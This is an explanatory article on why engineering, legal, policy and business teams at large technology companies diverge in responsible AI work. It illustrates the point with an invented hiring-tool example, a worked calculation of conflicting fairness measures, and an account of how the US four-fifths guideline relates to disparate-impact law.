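# Organisational silos and divergent vocabularies in responsible AI work at large technology companies

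## Who does responsible AI work in a large technology company?

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work a company does to find and reduce harms from its AI systems, including unfairness, loss of privacy and safety failures. No single department does all of it. Large technology companies divide their staff by type of work into departments called functions, such as engineering, legal, public policy and product management. An AI product passes through most of these before it reaches customers, and staff who notice a problem in one function often need a decision from another.

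Companies' own definitions are broader. Microsoft, on a customer help page titled *What is responsible AI?*, says it aims to put people first in design and weigh benefits against potential harms. Its six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Engineers can measure reliability, privacy is regulated by law, and accountability depends mostly on how managers run the company, so several functions can reasonably regard responsible AI as their work.

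Responsible AI became a corporate activity between about 2016 and 2018. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum on AI's effects. In June 2018, Google published its AI principles after staff protested against a military contract. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work. They searched for studies from 2018 onward, because they consider that the year most technology companies became actively engaged. In the earlier studies, the work usually started with individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated jobs and regular procedures, but also badly understaffed teams.

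### The functions

*Key Functions and Roles*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists who does what in trust and safety, a neighbouring field whose staff deal with abuse on online platforms. The table adapts that list to AI products. The technical functions are research, engineering and data science; the policy functions are legal, public policy and product policy; and the business functions are product management, sales and operations. The last two columns show a common pattern, but companies depart from it.

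| Function | What it produces | What counts as success | Usual reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | Models, code, internal tools | Model performance, reliability, delivery on time | Chief technology officer or head of engineering |
| Data science | Measurements of how a product behaves | Numbers that others can act on | Head of engineering or product |
| Legal | Advice on legal risk, replies to regulators | Few lawsuits and penalties | General counsel |
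| Public policy | Relations with governments and campaign groups | Workable laws, political goodwill | Head of corporate or legal affairs |
| Product or content policy | Rules for the product and its users | Rules that staff can apply consistently | Varies: trust and safety, legal or public policy |
| Product management | The plan: purpose, features, launch date | Use, revenue, launches on schedule | Head of product |
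| Sales | Contracts, reports of what customers want | Revenue | Head of sales |
| Operations and support | Daily case handling, incident response | Speed, cost and accuracy | Head of operations |

At large technology companies, "policy" covers two different jobs. Public policy staff deal with governments. They meet officials, advise colleagues on politics in each region and run campaigns to shape opinion. Product policy staff write the rules for a particular product, and content policy staff write the rules on what users may post. Lawyers are a separate group who advise on what the law permits and what a court might do. For example, a *Product Policy Lead, GenAI* listing at Google says the person hired would recommend policy on generative AI products to product managers and engineers, but would reach outside opinion-formers through a separate Government Affairs and Public Policy team.

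These groups can object to the same step for unrelated reasons. TSPA's *Policy Development*, for example, lists some likely worries about publishing a company's detailed enforcement guidelines. The guidelines change often, so a public version takes a lot of upkeep. Public policy staff may fear the public's reaction to detailed text on sensitive subjects, and the legal department may fear more litigation.

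Reporting lines can matter as much as job descriptions. Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021), drawing on reporting by POLITICO, said that Facebook's head of lobbying also oversaw content policy. A Facebook data scientist wrote in an internal presentation that public policy staff "commonly veto launches" that have large negative effects on politically sensitive actors. Facebook replied that public policy was one of many groups it consulted and that no team's opinion outweighed another's. At Google, the content and public policy teams had different bosses, and Twitter kept a firewall between its two teams. This was the situation in 2021, and the complaints concerned content moderation, but the differences show why outsiders should not treat "the policy team" as one body.

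Preventing harm is hard to count as an achievement. Alex Stamos, who teaches trust and safety at Stanford, told students that many executives see trust and safety work as a "cost center" because it involves disabling advertisements, blocking accounts and slowing development. In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* (2026), he recommended measurement partly to show executives that the work adds to the business. Responsible AI staff face a similar demand to justify their cost.

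### The jobs and the skills

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, made the most direct attempt to list responsible AI jobs. They collected 94 postings from employment sites and mailing lists between March 2020 and March 2022, analysed the 79 that met their criteria, and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They used the results to build an ontology, a structured list of seven occupations with the duties and skills of each.

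| Occupation | Postings | Main duties | Skills employers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, safety, privacy and related problems | Programming, research, clear writing; usually a PhD |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Impact assessments; liaison between research, product, policy and legal | Research methods, facilitation, knowledge of regulation, some programming |
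| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency; interpreting rules | Statistics, programming, familiarity with audits |
| Engineer | 8 | Tools and workflows for detecting bias and safety problems | Software and machine learning development |
| Manager | 7 | Bringing RAI into a product, or starting a company programme | Business sense, setting priorities, persuasion |
| Director | 4 | Company-wide strategy for applying principles | Leadership, relationship-building, technical and policy knowledge |
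| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting and applying policy; dealing with policymakers | Legal interpretation, familiarity with AI |

Technical occupations account for 42 of the 79 postings. That share probably reflects the search as well as the market, since the search terms included "AI ethics researcher" and "fairness OR transparency researcher/engineer". The postings were also all in English, came from North America and Europe, and predate the present generation of AI products, so the job descriptions are more useful than the counts.

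One detail in them bears directly on joint work. Employers wanted researchers in law and social science to have some programming and data analysis, so that they could follow the technical side. Most postings for engineers put little weight on communication, and only a few listed it as a requirement. On paper, at least, employers expected the policy-trained person to travel further. (Postings for technical researchers did stress communication, so this isn't a rule for every technical job.)

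In the job postings, employers who wanted a particular degree for a manager tended to ask for a technical one, but most of the five managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. Many interviewees had created their own positions or taken new ones. They often described themselves as translators and facilitators between groups, and some had to explain to colleagues why the company should pay for ethics assessments at all.

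A search for RAI job titles will miss much of the work. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs and found AI-related language in 51 percent of them, spread across compliance, legal and governance duties. Employers seem to be adding AI oversight to existing jobs. Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues likewise describe designers and program managers who coordinate RAI tasks between specialists. An RAI practitioner is therefore anyone who does this work, whether or not their job title mentions it.

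The same people can also be grouped by what they do to a system. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) separates leaders, designers, developers and evaluators. It counts both product managers and compliance experts as designers, because they help turn a business or policy goal into a technical problem. People in separate departments may therefore work on the same stage.

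### One feature from proposal to monitoring

Suppose a company that sells office software wants to add a tool that reads and ranks job applications for a recruiter. The example is invented, but its steps follow two Microsoft documents. The second version of the *Responsible AI Standard*, which Microsoft dates to 2022, is an internal rulebook, and *Responsible AI* describes Microsoft's internal review workflow. The rulebook mostly assigns duties to a product team as a whole, so the split between functions here is illustrative.

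1. Sales staff report that customers are struggling with the volume of applications. A product manager turns this into a plan that names the users, the decision the tool will inform and a launch date, and passes it to engineering.

2. Engineers register the system on an internal portal and, with the product manager, complete an impact assessment: a document on whom the tool could affect and how. It goes to a champion, an employee in the product organisation who promotes RAI practice there on behalf of a central team. Under the Standard, reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. Because the tool affects access to employment, extra requirements apply, and if it meets the definition of a "Sensitive Use" the team must also report it to the central Office of Responsible AI.

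3. Product policy staff write the rules of use, for instance whether a customer may reject applicants without a person reading the application. Lawyers advise on employment law where the tool will be on sale. Engineering receives both as requirements.

4. Data scientists check whether the training data include enough applicants from the groups that the impact assessment names as at risk. Engineers train the model and record what each input stands for and how well. Years of unbroken employment, say, may be a poor stand-in for skill. The model and this record go forward for testing.

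5. RAI practitioners and data scientists set a maximum acceptable difference between the rates at which the tool puts forward members of different groups, and then measure it. If the gap is too large, engineers rework the data, the model or its objective. The Standard concedes that this may appear to affect performance and that the right trade-off is seldom clear, and at this point it directs the team to an attorney. The team hands on a report of the results, with any remaining gap and the factors that might justify it.

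6. The product manager requests a launch review, the check a product must pass before release, with sign-off from named functions. In Microsoft's workflow, specialists in RAI, security and privacy examine sensitive cases and anything that uses generative AI. They need the data description, the list of possible harms and what the team has done about each. They can clear the tool or leave the engineers with requirements still to meet.

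7. On release, sales staff give customers documentation of the tool's limits, including group differences that remain. Public policy staff take the same facts to any government that asks about automated hiring.

8. Support staff collect complaints while engineers watch performance and data scientists repeat the tests. They send unresolved problems to the central RAI office. The team reviews the impact assessment at least once a year, and if evidence shows that the tool is unfit for its purpose, it must tell customers, withdraw that use, and either fix the problem or discontinue the tool.

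Microsoft's staff supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses from July 2025 to June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft also re-engineered the Standard that year, partly because the risks of AI agents can change as the agents interact with users and other systems, IT Brief UK reported. Current requirements may therefore differ in detail from the 2022 text. Microsoft now wants more continuous oversight across a product's life, which would make the eighth step much more work than it was for older software.

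### Silos and ordinary specialisation

Nobody in this sequence could do all eight steps alone, and a company would gain little by trying to hire someone who could. Most of the practitioners Rismani and Moon studied had specialised in one or two disciplines, even where job postings asked for many. An employment lawyer who cannot train a model and an engineer who has never read a discrimination statute are both specialists, and they can divide the work as long as each gets what they need from the other.

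A silo is a function or team whose information, goals and terms do not reach the others that depend on them. Suppose a data scientist on the screening tool finds that it marks down applicants with career gaps. The lawyer needs to receive this finding in words that make the legal risk plain. If it stays in the data scientist's notes, or arrives as one figure in a long table under a heading the lawyer does not recognise, the lawyer may approve the launch in good faith without knowing about it. A silo can cause this failure even when both people are skilled at their jobs.

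By this definition, an organisation chart cannot show where the silos are, because people in separate departments may exchange everything they need while people within one department may not. Deng and colleagues found recent studies in which work on AI systems was spread across teams in one organisation, and the resulting frictions limited what each team could see of the others' work.

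## Why do engineering, policy and business teams grow apart?

Researchers studied this question for decades before any company had a responsible AI team, mostly by looking at manufacturers. In their accounts, departments grow apart even when everyone is competent and means well, largely because each one adapts to its own work. Some of these differences are useful, so removing them all would probably harm the company.

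### Departments adapt to their surroundings

The standard starting point is a 1967 study by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, described in Tolbert and Hall's *Managing Organizational Environments*. Lawrence and Lorsch compared ten firms in three industries that changed at very different speeds. Six firms made plastics, two standardised containers and two packaged foods. Plastics products had short lives, and research on new ones was so uncertain that one manager said of customers' requirements, "you might as well be asking for the perfect plastic". The container firms made beer bottles, almost all brown and 12 ounces, and worried mainly about cost, quality and prompt delivery. Packaged foods fell in between.

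Lawrence and Lorsch also published a journal article that year on six firms. They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research. They explained that departments in the same firm diverge because each has to satisfy a different part of the outside world. Research staff deal with the state of the science, sales staff with the market, and production staff with equipment and costs.

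In the plastics firms Lawrence and Lorsch studied, the main departments differed in their goals, their time horizons, their reliance on formal rules, and their views of how colleagues should treat each other. Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences differentiation and the coordination of the departments' work integration. The plastics firms with the best financial results had a great deal of both. Differentiation brought conflict, which firms managed with more elaborate arrangements, including posts and offices that existed only to coordinate other departments. Successful container firms had much less differentiation, and outside plastics the link between structure and results was much weaker.

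A large AI company looks more like a plastics maker than a bottle maker. Its researchers can't predict which experiments will work, and a competitor may overtake their model within months. Its lawyers answer to courts and regulators that can take years to decide one case, while its sales staff may have quarterly targets. Lawyers who adopted the researchers' habit of quick trial and error would probably do their jobs worse. If Lawrence and Lorsch were right, such a company should keep these differences and put a lot of effort into integration.

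Ten firms from the 1960s, none of which made software, are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The departments in the article were sales, production and research, so applying its findings to lawyers and policy staff is an extrapolation. It is also uncertain whether coordinators made firms prosper, since prosperous firms can more easily afford them.

Some of the differences come from the professional backgrounds of the people each team hires. Tolbert and Hall note that firms with fast-changing technology often adopt the occupational standards of the scientists and engineers they employ. Law has a similar effect because it creates categories that people then use without thinking about them. They give the example of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which established gender discrimination as a category when many employers had no such concept. An employment lawyer reviewing a hiring tool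 starts from categories like this one, while a data scientist is more likely to start from the columns in the dataset.

### Thought worlds

Deborah Dougherty's *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms* (1992) shifted the explanation from departments' surroundings to how their members interpret a product. She examined the shared schemes that people in large firms used to make sense of innovation, and why they struggled to link what was technically possible with what customers would buy. One obstacle was departmental "thought worlds", her term for, roughly, each department's settled idea of what a product is and which facts about it matter. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list her four thought worlds as technical, field, manufacturing and planning.

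The invented tool from the previous section ranks job applications for recruiters. Engineers may see it as a ranking problem, sales staff as a way to keep customers, and lawyers as a selection procedure that a rejected applicant could challenge. None of these views is wrong, but each leaves out facts that the other teams need, and the people who hold it may not notice what is missing.

The other obstacle Dougherty identified was organisational routine, which made the learning problem worse. The slides list routines for relations between departments, for defining the market and for product standards. An AI equivalent would be a launch form with one box per department. Engineers would fill in the accuracy box, lawyers would fill in the legal box, and neither group would have a reason to ask what the other wrote. Successful innovators in Dougherty's study overcame both obstacles, so neither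 is a fixed feature of large firms.

It is less clear how much thought worlds change what managers decide. Weeth, Prigge and Homburg (2019), in *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment*, described an ongoing debate over whether and how they do. Dougherty's later work gave more weight to power. Dougherty and Hardy (1996), in *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations*, studied 15 firms averaging 54,000 employees. The firms struggled to connect new products with their existing resources and strategy, and the innovators lacked the power to do so.

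Teams can also come into conflict without misunderstanding each other. *Organizing for Synergies*, by Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, presents an economic model of a company with separate business units and one company-wide function. In the model, this division itself leads managers of the central function to want too much standardisation and managers of the units to want too much local adaptation. Similarly, a central RAI office could easily want the same impact assessment for every product while a product team wants an exemption.

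### Three kinds of boundary

Paul Carlile, a researcher on management and information systems, offered a way to tell these problems apart. He began with an ethnographic study, *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, of four functions that depended on one another to create and produce a high-volume product. He described knowledge as localised, embedded and invested within a function, meaning that people learn things to solve the problems in front of them, build what they learn into their daily practice, and then have a stake in it. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, Carlile (2004) then distinguished three kinds of boundary between functions, each harder to cross than the last and each needing a different process.

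At a **syntactic** boundary, the terms are unfamiliar. Suppose a data scientist tells a lawyer that the hiring tool fails equalised odds, a term the lawyer has never heard. A model passes this test when its true positive and false positive rates are the same for every group. The data scientist can explain that the tool puts forward 80 percent of the suitable men but only 60 percent of the suitable women, and that equalised odds also requires equal rates among unsuitable applicants. Carlile called the remedy transfer, in which the two sides agree on terms and a format and then send the information across. A glossary and a standard report template would solve most of the problem.

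At a **semantic** boundary, both sides know the word but mean different things by it. An engineer who says a hiring tool has been "validated" usually means it performed well on data held out of training. To a US employment lawyer, validating a hiring test generally means producing evidence that its scores relate to the job. The lawyer may believe this evidence exists when nobody has collected it. This is more dangerous than an unfamiliar term because neither person has a reason to ask what the other means.

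Carlile's remedy here is translation. Each side explains what it does under that name, and they may then need separate words for the two activities. Companies often rely on a person who knows both fields, or on a boundary object, which is a document or tool that several groups share but each interprets in its own way. *AI LEGO* (2025) cites earlier studies in which AI teams made do with a mix of meetings, tickets and shared documents, many of them general-purpose tools that staff had adapted.

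At a **pragmatic** boundary, the parties understand each other, but at least one of them stands to lose from a change. Suppose everyone now agrees that the hiring tool marks down applicants with career gaps because it counts years of unbroken employment. Removing that input means retraining the model, and engineers have built other parts of the tool around it. The product manager has promised customers a delivery date. The lawyer may also have something at stake, having cleared the input in earlier advice.

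Explaining the problem better won't settle this. Wlazlak, in *Integration Across Knowledge Boundaries During New Product Introduction*, notes that people are often reluctant to change knowledge they have invested in, so they have to negotiate interests as well as translate meanings. Carlile called the remedy transformation because people must alter some of what they know and create something new. The engineers might find another measure of experience, the lawyer might revise the advice, and the product manager might launch later or without the ranking feature. If they can't agree, someone with authority over all of them has to decide.

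Transformation still depends on shared terms and meanings, so it makes sense to check those first, and they are also the easiest to fix. But if each side can state the other's position accurately and still refuses to change its own, the company has a pragmatic boundary, and another glossary won't help. Carlile's framework is better for diagnosing a boundary than for estimating how common each type is. In a working paper with almost the same title, Carlile illustrated it with a single case, the development of a new engineering tool at an automotive firm.

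### Conway's law

Divisions between teams can also end up in the product. Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organisations design systems that copy their own communication structures. Fred Brooks later named this idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

In Conway's argument, every part of a system has a group that designed it. Two parts can work together only if their groups talked and agreed on how the parts connect. A drawing of the system, with parts as points and connections as lines, will therefore match a drawing of the organisation, except that a group that designed several parts appears as one point in the second drawing. Conway concluded that choosing how to organise a team already rules out some designs, because the team lacks the lines of communication they need.

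In one of his examples, eight people had to write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Managers put five people on the compiler for the COBOL language and three on the one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway thought the effect would be stronger in larger organisations. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so eight people form 28 pairs and two hundred form 19,900. Large organisations have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and those restrictions shape the design.

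If one group trains a company's models, another handles safety, and the two meet only at the launch review, Conway's argument predicts that the product will be divided the same way. It would consist of a model with separate safety parts around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The company would tend to neglect fixes that need both groups, like a change to the training data or the model's objective. In the hiring example, the safety group could add a warning to the rankings or ask for a delay, but it would struggle to replace the input that penalises career gaps because the engineers chose it months earlier.

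A separate safety layer is sometimes a reasonable design, because engineers can update a filter without retraining the model and may be able to use it with several models. It works less well when a safety property depends on many parts at once. Whether the hiring tool treats groups differently depends on its data, its objective and the rules on how recruiters may use it, so no single add-on is likely to control that.

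Conway's law has more support in studies of firms and industries than in studies of open collaborative projects. *Harvard Business Review* rejected Conway's paper because, as he recalled, its editors said he had not proved his thesis, but researchers have tested it a good deal since then. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70 percent gave strong evidence of a match, 22 percent partial support and 8 percent none. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, 56 percent did not support the idea. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital technologies that let people coordinate in new ways.

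So "law" is too strong, though the pattern is common inside companies. A match also doesn't show that the organisation shaped the product, because, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, the influence can run the other way or both ways. For example, a company may have a separate safety team because its products already had separate safety components.

Colfer and Baldwin also found that firms whose structure closely matches the current design may miss a new one that arises elsewhere. For industries with fast-changing technology, they favour partial mirroring, in which people know about more of the system than they work on. At an AI company, RAI staff would understand how engineers train a model, and engineers would know roughly what discrimination law requires. The job postings in the previous section suggest that employers sought technical knowledge in RAI staff more than legal knowledge in engineers.

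### When separation is useful

One reason to keep teams apart is to maintain deep expertise. A lone employment lawyer inside a product team has no other lawyers nearby to catch a mistake, and may lose touch with new case law. Separate units can also help a company pursue conflicting aims, according to *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, which studies firms that try to explore new possibilities while making the most of existing ones. Like Lawrence and Lorsch, though, the paper treats separation as insufficient, because someone still has to combine what the units produce.

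Reviewers also need independence. If the person who checks the hiring tool reports to the product manager, and the product manager's bonus depends on the launch date, the check is much less reliable. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Hadley and colleagues for Algorithm Review Boards, modelled on the boards that vet research on human subjects, to formalise cross-functional and outside oversight. Independence can even justify hiding some information from engineers. If they see the exact test cases reviewers will use, they may tune the model to those cases, perhaps without meaning to, and the test will then show little about how the model treats anyone else.

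Teams also grow apart because some information is confidential. Applicants' personal data and the details of an unpatched security flaw should reach only the people who need them. Commercial secrecy may matter too. Lee found that firms that integrated research with their other units reported more innovation and held more patents, with some evidence that the benefit was weaker in industries where secrecy was especially important. This finding is about innovation, so it doesn't show that secrecy improves safety work.

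Lawyers also have good reason to limit who reads their advice. Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from its opponents in court, but the company can lose that protection by circulating the advice too widely. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied privilege to what employees had told company lawyers, and held that it protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A lawyer can therefore keep a memo on the hiring tool's legal risk within a small group while data scientists send engineers the measured gap between men and women. It is harder to tell what is privileged when lawyers commission the tests themselves. A company that ran all its bias testing that way could leave its engineers without the results they need to fix the model.

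Separation between teams can be a safeguard or a defect, depending mostly on what it blocks. A firewall like Twitter's, between public policy and content policy, can block political pressure while still letting findings through. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of AI governance in industry, describes gaps that nobody seems to have designed as safeguards. Compliance teams were often cut off from operations, which limited their oversight, and some departments wanted another department to take charge of AI compliance, especially its paperwork.

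Managers could assess a barrier between teams by asking what harm it prevents and who is responsible for passing on the facts that people on the other side need. In the hiring tool example, the reviewer's separate boss and the hidden test cases both pass this test, as long as somebody sends the engineers the results, but a rule that kept those results from the lawyer would fail it.

The reasons teams grow apart can change as the technology does. Conway warned that the need to communicate depends on a system's current design, and that the first design is almost never the best one. Content moderation is a recent example. When human moderators decided which posts to remove by applying a written policy, the policy writers could work largely apart from machine learning staff. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) considers moderation in which the policy text becomes the instructions for a language model,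 so a change of wording can change what the system removes. It recommends regular joint sessions and shared documentation so that the two groups work together rather than one after the other. It also suggests that companies may eventually merge the two jobs, much as biology and computer science produced bioinformaticians.

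## Which words mean different things to different teams?

Fairness, bias, risk, safety and AI are everyday words in technology companies, but each has several meanings. In Carlile's terms, they mark semantic boundaries. The table gives a typical meaning for each function. It simplifies a good deal, and the research behind it covers academic fields and published documents more than conversations inside companies.

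| Word | Engineers and data scientists | Lawyers | Policy staff | Commercial staff | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A statistical test across groups | No unlawful discrimination; a proper procedure | A result that officials and the public will accept | The same rules for every customer | Whether the product can launch with its current error rates |
| Bias | Systematic error in data or a model | Discrimination that someone could prove | Favouring one social or political group | A complaint that could lose a customer | Whether engineers may collect and use data on race and sex |
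| Risk | Chance and severity of a failure | Exposure to lawsuits and penalties | Harm to the public, or a political backlash | Lost sales or a late launch | Which problems the team must fix before release |
| Safety | Reliable operation, or a model that avoids dangerous behaviour | No defect that creates liability | Protection from abuse, or from catastrophe | An assurance that customers want | What a "safety review" covers |
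| AI | Software that pursues a set objective | Whatever the relevant law defines | Often, software that resembles human thought | A selling point | Whether a product enters responsible AI review at all |

### Fairness

Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, compared how several fields use the word "fairness". They started with the literature of their own fields, including computer science, statistics and law, and followed its references into philosophy. In law, they found, fairness covers both protection from discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and due process, which includes a person's chance to see the evidence behind a decision and challenge it. Social scientists tend to look at how institutions and power shape people's opportunities. In mathematics and computer science, fairness usually means a property that can be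 calculated for a specific task.

People using these different meanings of "fair" would examine different parts of the hypothetical tool that ranks job applications. A data scientist would compare error rates between men and women. A lawyer might also want to know whether rejected applicants can find out why and contest the result. A product manager could sincerely call the tool fair because everyone fills in the same form and faces the same cutoff. Adding an appeals process would address one of the lawyer's concerns but leave the data scientist's error rates almost unchanged.

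The best-known argument of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not re-arrested within two years, the tool had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a given score meant the same chance of re-arrest whatever the person's race. Mulligan and colleagues point out that the two sides agreed about how the tool performed but disagreed about what fairness requires.

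Mathematicians later showed that no adjustment could have satisfied both definitions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that they conflict wherever groups differ and prediction is imperfect. Engineers therefore can't act on a request to "make it fair" until somebody picks a definition. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites a 2018 survey that listed 20 definitions for yes-or-no decisions alone. Asking the public may not settle the choice. In the studies the paper reviews, people generally failed to agree, and their judgements depended heavily on whether the outcome favoured them.

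People also use "algorithm" to mean different things. Computer scientists usually mean the procedure that the computer carries out, while many social scientists include the people and institutions around it. The difference matters when judging a tool, because staff can change what it does in practice. Mulligan and colleagues describe research by Angèle Christin, who found that probation officers altered the inputs to risk tools until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. A test of the software alone would have missed this. Recruiters could do something similar with a ranking tool.

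To help with such disputes, Mulligan and colleagues devised the Fairness Analytic, a set of questions under six headings: theory, relationship to society, unfairness, protection, provision and context. A team would use it to work out, for instance, whom fairness should protect and whether fairness applies to a score or to the whole hiring process. They demonstrated it on the COMPAS dispute after the fact. It clarifies that dispute well, but this is weak evidence that it would help a product team working towards a launch date.

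### A worked example

Suppose the hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 600 qualified applicants and group B has 400. In both groups, the tool invites 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones, so it meets equalised odds.

It invites 520 people from A, of whom 480 are qualified and 40 unqualified, and 380 from B, of whom 320 are qualified and 60 unqualified. The invitation rates are 52 percent and 38 percent. Dividing the second by the first gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.73, below the 0.80 in a US guideline known as the four-fifths rule.

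A third measure is the share of invitations that go to qualified people. It is 92 percent in A (480 of 520) and 84 percent in B (320 of 380). Fairness researchers call equality on this measure predictive parity, and Northpointe's defence of COMPAS rested on a similar idea. A recruiter might care about this measure more than the other two, since it shows how likely an invited person is to be qualified.

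The data scientist can report that the tool is fair, the lawyer object that it looks discriminatory, and the recruiter complain that it is less reliable for group B. All three have calculated correctly. The table compares the original screen with two attempts to meet the guideline, and with a perfect screen that invites every qualified applicant and nobody else.

| Screen | Invited from A | Invited from B | Selection-rate ratio | Equalised odds | Qualified share of invitations (A, B) |
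|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 520 | 380 | 0.73 | Met | 92%, 84% |
| 36 more invitations for B only | 520 | 416 | 0.80 | Broken | 92%, 77% to 86% |
| False positive rate of 23% in both groups | 572 | 458 | 0.80 | Met | 84%, 70% |
| Perfect | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | Met | 100%, 100% |

Inviting 36 more people from B alone meets the guideline but breaks equalised odds, whichever 36 are chosen. If all of them are qualified, B's true positive rate rises to 89 percent while A's stays at 80. If none are qualified, B's false positive rate rises to 16 percent while A's stays at 10.

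Raising the false positive rate to 23 percent in both groups satisfies both tests. It also adds 130 interviews, all with unqualified people, and lowers the qualified share of invitations to 84 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B.

The perfect screen does worst on the guideline, which suggests that better engineering won't remove the conflict. To see why, let *t* be the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the same in both groups. The tool invites 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of group A and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of group B. The guideline requires group B's rate to be at least 0.8 times group A's, which simplifies to *t* ≤ 3.5*f*. To pass both tests, the tool can be at most 3.5 times as likely to invite a qualified applicant as an unqualified one, but the original screen is eight times as likely. With these applicants, the company can meet both tests only by making the tool worse at telling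 who is qualified.

Completely equal invitation rates, a standard called demographic parity, would be harsher still. Combined with equalised odds, they would require *t* = *f*, and the tool would be no better than a lottery. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the general result, that no algorithm can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all at once. (There are exceptions when the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or when prediction is perfect and the definitions in question are the last two.)

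A glossary would help these colleagues up to a point. If the data scientist's report calls the tool "fair", the lawyer may approve it without learning that the selection-rate ratio is 0.73. If a shared glossary replaces that word with three entries, for equalised odds, the selection-rate ratio and the qualified share of invitations, the lawyer will see the problem before launch. But the glossary won't change the ratio, so the company will still have to choose between defending that figure, paying for 130 more interviews with unqualified people, and treating the two groups differently.

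Employers may be able to satisfy both tests without changing the model, by attracting more qualified applicants from group B. The original screen would pass both if 452 of the 1,000 applicants from B were qualified. But attracting applicants is the recruiters' job, and the engineers may never meet them.

The example also assumes that everyone knows who is qualified. A real company would have only a stand-in, such as past hiring decisions or performance ratings. If the stand-in undercounts qualified people with career gaps, equalised odds may appear to hold when they don't. COMPAS had the same weakness, because it predicted arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

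### The four-fifths guideline and US law

The guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment discrimination. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

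Disparate impact is the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that computer scientists have confused this idea with the four-fifths rule. They trace the error to a 2015 paper that defined a dataset as having disparate impact when the ratio of selection rates is 0.8 or lower. That definition dropped the guideline's words "generally" and "evidence", and applied to decisions outside employment. It also compared each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate, so it could miss cases where the majority does worse.

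A court's finding takes more work. Lawyers first have to choose the right comparison population. To judge the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn, they might use residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. They then need a suitable statistical test, and courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. In the hiring example, the 36 extra invitations bring the rates to 52 percent and 41.6 percent, which meets the guideline exactly. But by a standard test, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million, so the company could still face strong statistical evidence against it. If each group had only ten applicants and the tool invited five from one and three from the other, the ratio of 0.6 would fall short of the guideline, but the evidence would be very weak.

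A selection-rate ratio is also only a starting point for a disparate-impact claim, because it cannot settle the second or third of the claim's three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sets out these steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

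Software has helped spread the confusion. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined in February 2022 suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for one, Aequitas, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, including false positive rates, and described a result within it as passing the audit. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold and called its measure the selection-rate ratio, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who could not find a threshold there and used the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

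The guideline may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office noted that the guidelines were still in effect.

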